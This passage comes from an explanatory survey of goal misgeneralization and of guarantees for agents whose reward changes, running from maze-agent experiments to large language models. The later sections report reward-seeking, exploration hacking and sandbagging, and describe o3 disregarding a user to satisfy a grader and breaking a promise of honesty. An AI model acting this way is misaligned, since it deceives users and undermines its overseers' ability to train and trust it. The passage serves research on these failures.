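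- **Shared features crowded out new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Because of the last effect, the order of training matters when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals share no features.

Agents do not always prefer shape. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this preference for colour appeared in several training runs with different random seeds. The two groups used different networks, images and objects, any of which might explain the difference. The same study trained 100 agents that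 differed only in their seeds, because two equally capable agents could still learn different goals. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history.

Like Turner's maze agents, these agents are evidence against treating all goals compatible with training as equally likely. An agent trained on red crosses could have learned to value crosses, red objects or only red crosses, and it would have earned the same return in training.

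### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by ten features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for everything else.
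2. Give the agent a list w of ten hidden numbers, all with the same starting value.
3. Calculate the value of each object as v = φ·Sw, where φ is its list of features and S is a 10-by-10 matrix. This matrix controls how quickly training changes the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the others.
4. Turn the values into probabilities. If the maze contains objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.
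5. For each stage of training, adjust w in 100 steps. Each step moves w in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching the goal plus an entropy bonus, which has a temperature of τ.
6. Begin the next stage with the w from the end of the last one.

The starting value, τ and the entries of S are 57 numbers in all, and they are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose them to make the predictions fit the observed choices as closely as possible.

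Without a distractor, the simulated training stops once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal ends with a value of 1.43, and the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time when it is the only object. Many lists w give the goal this value, and training moves to the nearest one. It changes the agent's other preferences only as a side effect, so an old goal keeps most of its value unless its features interact with those of the new goal.

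The published numbers are enough to work out what the model predicts for particular histories. The table gives the predicted chance that an agent reaches an object when nothing else is in the maze:

| Training | Red cross | Blue cross | Blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 81% | 64% | 14% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 81% | 31% | 41% |
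| Red cross, then red diamond | 92% | 55% | 31% |

In the second row, the agent is more likely to go to a blue cross than to a red one, although a blue cross was never its goal. It learned to value blue in the first stage and crosses in the second. In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts training on the red cross, so the goal's value needs to rise less and crosses gain less value in the second stage. Reversing the order raises the chance of reaching a blue cross from 31% to 55%.

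### How well the predictions hold up

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions of itself. They measured the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, and how often the model picked the right object in pairs where the agent had a clear preference.

| Version | Average KL divergence | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| All goals, but not their order | 0.153 | 87.1% |
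| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

Ignoring the first stage does far more damage than ignoring the order of the stages. Order does affect individual agents, but it explains little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture its effects.

The model also worked for agents it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, the divergence on these was 0.153. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with a divergence of 0.185.

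The predictions could still improve, since scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices reach a divergence of 0.092, the lowest that any set of scores can achieve. Accuracy also falls from 87.7% to 79.0% if the comparison leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving them out probably gives more weight to pairs that the agent mostly ignored, where its preferences are harder to predict. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses but neither red objects nor crosses in general. All the evidence comes from one training algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze.

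### Why a good prediction is not a guarantee

The first three agents in the table of training histories have the same final goal and the same chance of reaching it, so a theorem that uses only the current reward and the agent's regret under it must give the same bounds for all three. Its bound on how often they pick up a lone blue cross has to include everything from 31% to 90%. A narrower bound would need an assumption about the agent's earlier training, or tests of the agent with blue crosses.

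This doesn't contradict the count inequality or the other results for agents that optimise a new reward. After a change of goal, the agents' returns often dropped but recovered quickly, so the agents may have been close to optimal in mazes that contained only the new goal. The difficulty arises with objects that were absent from the last stage, because collecting or leaving them could not affect the training return in that stage.

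Latent policy gradients take the history into account, but they don't limit the error for any particular agent. The predicted probabilities for a pair of objects were off by a total variation distance of 0.20 on average, so some predictions must have been worse. Brown and Young derived their geometry for the ten hidden numbers, not for the network, so turning the method into a guarantee would require a proof that real training stays within a known distance of simulated training.

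Testing a frozen agent directly gives a modest guarantee without any theory of training. Suppose an agent chooses the blue cross in 70 of 100 independent random mazes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a range of 14 percentage points either side of the observed rate will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. To cover all 276 pairs at once with the same confidence, each range must extend 22 points either side. The guarantee holds for any network, but only for the objects in the test and for mazes drawn in the same way. It would not cover a yellow cross or a larger maze, where a prediction from the training history could still be useful.

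### Trying to edit an agent's goal

If an agent stored its goal in one identifiable place, a designer could read the goal before transfer and replace it with the new one. The agent would then pursue the new reward without retraining, and the proofs for replanning agents might apply to it. One researcher tried this with an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

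The researcher first looked for the goal in the network's internal activity by training simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the game state given to the agent. The results were therefore no evidence that the network represented a goal separately from the game state. Adding the directions found by the probes to the network's activity also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

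The second attempt changed the weights, the network's learned parameters:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed the most.
3. Copy only those into the original agent, and measure its return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained one. Different training runs with the same reward changed many of the same weights. When the researcher copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

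The transplant is of limited use because the designer must first retrain a copy of the agent on the new reward. The researcher found no general mechanism that could be set to pursue an arbitrary goal, and concluded that the edits probably strengthened reflexes tied to particular tasks, such as attacking a nearby cow, without affecting any long-term planning. There was no evidence that this agent stored a list of reward weights that a designer could overwrite.

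## Whether the assumptions hold for large models

The proofs rely on different combinations of four assumptions: the outcomes can be listed and counted, the environment's dynamics are known, the agent is close to optimal under the new reward, and training covered the differences that matter after transfer. All four are hard to satisfy for large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt at a task, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote.

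### Counting what a model does

Researchers can count a model's behaviour if they decide in advance what to count. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recorded whether each program a model wrote had a certain feature, such as double quotes instead of single ones. The share of programs with the feature is an expected count, because the feature is counted at most once per episode. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share in 300 independent attempts is within 8 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. The researchers discarded attempts that ended in garbled text or gave no valid solution, so their shares describe only the remaining attempts.

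Behaviour that nobody thought to count is a bigger problem. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks with many correct solutions, such as writing software or giving research advice. A misaligned model could earn full reward every time while choosing correct solutions that leave a program open to later attack. As in the gem example, a bound on regret leaves the agent free to choose among solutions that earn the same reward, and there may be millions of them.

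AISI proposes testing whether methods such as entropy bonuses and KL penalties can make a model choose at random among correct solutions. But an agent under a KL limit can stay close to a model that imitates trusted people and still do things those people would never do.

### Dynamics that nobody can write down

The linear program needs transition probabilities, and even a simple shield needs a list of the states each action can lead to. Nobody has such a list for a model that edits files, runs programs and writes to people. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of modelling real systems partly to their openness, complexity and unpredictability.

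Their main theorem offers a way around this. If an agent is near-optimal at enough different goals, an observer can work out the dynamics from the agent's choices, and so would not need to know them in advance.

### What a competent agent must know

The agent in the theorem pursues a given goal, which can be a chain of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such chains. Its failure rate is at most δ, meaning that its chance of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the state, follows a deterministic policy and can get from any state to any other.

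Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the policy alone, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever releases a red gem 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and the observer doesn't know this:

1. Ask the agent to pull the lever ten times and get either at most r red gems or more than r. The agent has to commit to one of the two before it starts.
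2. Read from the policy which one it would pick. Nobody has to pull the lever.
3. Repeat for every r from 0 to 10. An optimal agent picks "more than r" while r is small and switches to "at most r" at the median number of red gems.
4. Work out which probabilities fit the switching point.

For this lever, the agent still picks "more than 6" at r = 6, which succeeds 65% of the time, but at r = 7 it picks "at most 7", which succeeds 62% of the time. The observer can conclude that the lever releases red gems between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%.

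An imperfect agent can switch only slightly away from the right point. It can pick the less likely option only if that option's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. The two chances add up to 1, so the option it picks has a chance of at least (1 − δ)/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number lands far from its average, then limits how far the switching point can be from the average number of red gems. Dividing that limit by the number of pulls gives a bound of the same form as the published one.

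| Sub-goals n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 50% | Largest error if P = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10% | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 51 | 90% | 31.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,001 | 10% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,001 | 90% | 7.1 points | 1.4 points |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent can still reveal its environment accurately, provided it maintains that rate on very long goals. However, the error of 2.1 percentage points in the last column is about twice the size of a 1% probability, so the agent may contain no information about rare events, including disasters.

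Goals that the agent must meet on its next step are an exception. An agent that always pulls the lever more likely to give a red gem behaves the same whether the two levers give red 90% and 80% of the time or 10% and 5%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about how large any single transition probability is.

They also tested the method on agents that learned from random movements in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

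### From an extracted model to a bound on counts

In principle, a designer could feed the extracted probabilities into the linear program and use the simulation lemma to allow for their errors, but the numbers are discouraging. In the earlier example, an error of 0.001 per step let the gem count differ by about 1.2 over 50 steps. For an action with two equally likely outcomes and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the published bound guarantees an error that small only at more than 500,000 sub-goals. An exactly optimal agent would need about 500 pulls.

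The number of goals needed is also a problem. Nayebi puts it at roughly n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With n = 50, that is 100,000 goals for 20 states and five actions, and more than 10^18 for the 10-by-10 grid with 20 gems and four actions.

The grid breaks an assumption as well, because once the agent has picked up a gem that doesn't come back, it can never return to the earlier state. A model that sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file can't return to its earlier state either.

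The theorem's contrapositive is more useful for large models. If a domain's dynamics are too complicated to learn, no agent can have a low failure rate on long goals there, so the bounds for near-optimal agents apply to no agent in that domain. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a domain will have to keep learning as it acts.

### Weaker assumptions

Nayebi's theorems cover agents that act at random, see only part of their environment and do badly at some goals, as real agents often do. The theorems assume only that the agent's regret is low on average over a set of test goals, each of which amounts to a bet. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w has a normalised regret of two thirds of w. If its regret is at most 0.1, it picks the wrong side at most 15% of the time.

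When the agent sees the whole state, the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret), plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. (The theorem permits many other choices of the constants 1.73 and 1.5.) With an average regret of 0.05 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.09. Longer goals barely lower it further, because the regret term doesn't shrink with n. An agent with low average regret can still fail at every goal that involves a few particular transitions, and its choices then give no information about those transitions.

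When the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so nobody can recover the true ones. The theorem instead limits what the agent can forget. Suppose two rooms look the same, and a lever gives a red gem 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The agent could tell them apart by remembering the corridor it came through. If it forgets, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average normalised regret is 0.44. On a test of such pairs, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can confuse at most 11% of them.

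In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) compares an agent with one-step goals to a thermostat, which controls the temperature without predicting anything. For a large model, the practical difficulty is finding test goals that resemble its real work and have a known best possible success rate.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved that an optimal policy for a single reward carries exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions (n is no longer the number of sub-goals). With three states and two actions, this is 3 bits.

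The proof counts the deterministic policies, of which there are m^n, or eight in this example. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its action and a second policy's action in each state makes the second policy optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities to one eighth.

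In the environment with 20 states and five actions, n log m is about 46 bits. Describing that environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so an agent that is perfect at one task needs to know very little about it. The number of bits is the same for every reward that isn't constant, so we can't tell from it which reward the agent was optimising, or whether what the agent knows would help it with another one.

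Harwood and colleagues assume exact optimality, a deterministic policy and a fully visible state. They also assume that before seeing the policy, the observer has no reason to expect one action to behave differently from another. This last assumption is unrealistic for a model that can choose between doing nothing and deleting a file.

### Whether large models are near-optimal

All three sets of theorems assume that the agent is competent. Verifying this for a large model would require knowing the best possible return, which nobody knows for open-ended tasks.

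AISI also raises a concern it calls exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying its best options during training so that training doesn't reinforce them and change its behaviour. The trained model could then be far from optimal, so a proof that every optimal policy is safe would not cover it. Whether this happens in practice is one of the agenda's open questions.

One of AISI's suggestions is to let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best. In the gem example, if the best attempt earns 5 and the agent earns 4, the agent's regret is at least 1. Like Varian's measure for firms, this gives a lower bound on the regret, but the theorems require an upper bound.

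### What large models pursue

A large model could also be competent and still not pursue the new reward. Its weights usually stay fixed after deployment, which suggests a frozen policy, but a language model can read about a reward and act on what it has read. Højmark and colleagues illustrate this with a case they selected, in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number while accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and tried to satisfy the grader. One selected case is enough to show that a network with fixed weights can behave like a replanning agent.

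They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In ordinary use, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend often act alike, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI changed the models' beliefs:

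1. Write a description of a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. These describe what each authority wants but not how AI models behave.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
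4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and compare what they do.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work either. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

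The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. In short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

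| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the grader actually gave a reward of 1 for the behaviour it preferred and 0 otherwise, the late version would have a regret of 0.13 in one case and 0.09 in the other, compared with 0.60 and 0.24 for the early version. The late version is therefore much closer to what the proofs for optimising agents assume. However, after learning that the grader rewards finishing, it still broke promises at close to its original rate. The large difference comes from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty.

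Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, their preferences changed little over the run. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking, and anyone who wants to apply a theorem to a particular model has to test that model.

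### Which bounds apply

In the gem example, a reward-seeking agent that learns of the new reward collects three blue gems after the change, and the bounds for optimising agents can apply to it. An agent whose fixed goal is red gems still collects no blue gems, and only the bounds for frozen policies can cover it.

A real model may follow the new reward in some episodes and its old goal in others. Suppose it follows the new reward in 78% of episodes. It then collects 2.34 blue gems on average and has a regret of 0.44. If it follows the new reward in only 16% of episodes, it collects 0.48 on average and has a regret of 1.68. The 78% and 16% are the differences from the promise task, used here only as an illustration because nobody has measured how o3 would respond to a change in the value of gems.

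Three complications arise even for a thoroughly reward-seeking model:

- It follows the reward it believes in, so wrong beliefs add to its regret.
- It may seek reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect it.
- If it believes that no grader is present, the reward it was tracking is undefined. The bounds for optimising agents then say nothing about it. The bounds for frozen policies help only if similar situations were common enough in training.

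### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to describe how training changes the frequency of a behaviour with equations like those biologists use for natural selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one for GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, and those attempts earn an average advantage of A, which measures how far their reward is above that of the group. Each batch then adds an amount proportional to π × A to the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to show it. The log-weight therefore grows ten times as fast for a behaviour found in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 1 as for one found in 1% with an advantage of 2.

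The Beam researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage together predicted its later course better than the initial frequency alone. They compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. Changing the reward changes the advantage, so the same equation could help forecast which behaviours will spread if training continues under a new reward. It doesn't bound the forecast's error for any one model.

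The same reasoning suggests why varied training might favour reward-seeking. If 1,000 batches of training are divided equally among 100 kinds of task, ten batches reinforce a rule that helps with only one kind, while all 1,000 reinforce a strategy that helps with every kind, such as working out what the grader will reward. If each starts with a probability of 1% and every useful batch adds 0.01 to its log-odds, the special rule ends at 1.1% and the general strategy at 99.6%. With only one kind of task, every batch would reinforce both, so the general strategy would have no advantage.

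This arithmetic assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between tasks and that growth doesn't depend on how common a behaviour already is. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, treats both assumptions more carefully. In the model, reward-seeking can beat a single task's own rule if it starts out more effective or improves faster. As the number of tasks grows, reward-seeking usually gains an advantage, provided it carries over at least as well as the task-specific rules do. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to win.

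The post lists several unrealistic assumptions. One is that learning to do a task directly doesn't make the model better at doing it by thinking about reward. A commenter objected that reward-seeking may depend on task skills and add overhead, in which case improving the skills alone would work better in training. Another commenter thought that motives specific to one kind of task might make the best strategies easier to find.

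Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

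Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Models with different motivations from this family could behave identically in training but respond differently when the reward changes.

### When more training situations don't help

For the mouse in the maze, the remedy for a proxy goal was to train on enough levels where the proxy and the true goal require different actions. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. If a sign in every level of the door example showed which door the grader would reward, an agent that followed the sign would open the right door every time, however many unusual levels the designer added. Its regret would be zero in every level, so even minimax regret training would create no pressure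 to change it.

The minimax regret theorem still holds for this agent, which will do well in any level with a correct sign. But if the sign disappears after transfer, the agent faces situations unlike any in training, and its perfect training record doesn't determine which door it will open. The problem gets worse if the grader is sometimes wrong during training, because an agent that follows the sign then earns more reward than one that looks for the gem.

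The designer could add levels without signs, but a large model may infer what the grader rewards from many other clues, such as a file of tests. It is hard to remove all of these clues when nobody can list them. Goals learned earlier may also survive later training, as Brown and Young found in small mazes.

### Proofs or assumptions

AISI's agenda opens with a call to "prove when [AI agents] can't game, sandbag or exploit rewards", where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. Most of the problems it then lists are experimental, such as building deliberately misaligned models, measuring how thoroughly models explore, and attacking the models that assign rewards. Some algorithms are meant for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to judge. The agenda says that proving these algorithms stable may be impossible and suggests measuring the effects of small disturbances.

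Researchers have been proving new theorems fairly quickly. Richens and colleagues left open the question of partly hidden environments in 2025, and Nayebi answered it the following year. AI systems can now prove hard theorems too, which should speed up this work, but it is unclear whether anyone has used them to prove guarantees about transfer. GPT-5.3-codex had a smaller role in *Physics of RL*, writing the code for the simulations.

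Such a system might reduce the number of sub-goals in the bound of Richens and colleagues, or extend the result of Harwood and colleagues to nearly optimal agents. But realistic assumptions are scarcer than proofs, and the system could not make unrealistic ones true. For example, it could not restore a deleted file or list everything a coding agent might do.

The most useful assumption would be one that researchers could test on a real model. For example, suppose that no change in a gem agent's beliefs about the grader shifts more than 16% of its probability from some options to others. If no episode has more than four blue gems, changing those beliefs can then alter the expected blue count by at most 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. The proof takes one line, but establishing the 16% limit would mean testing every belief the agent might come to hold, and Højmark and colleagues tested only a handful.
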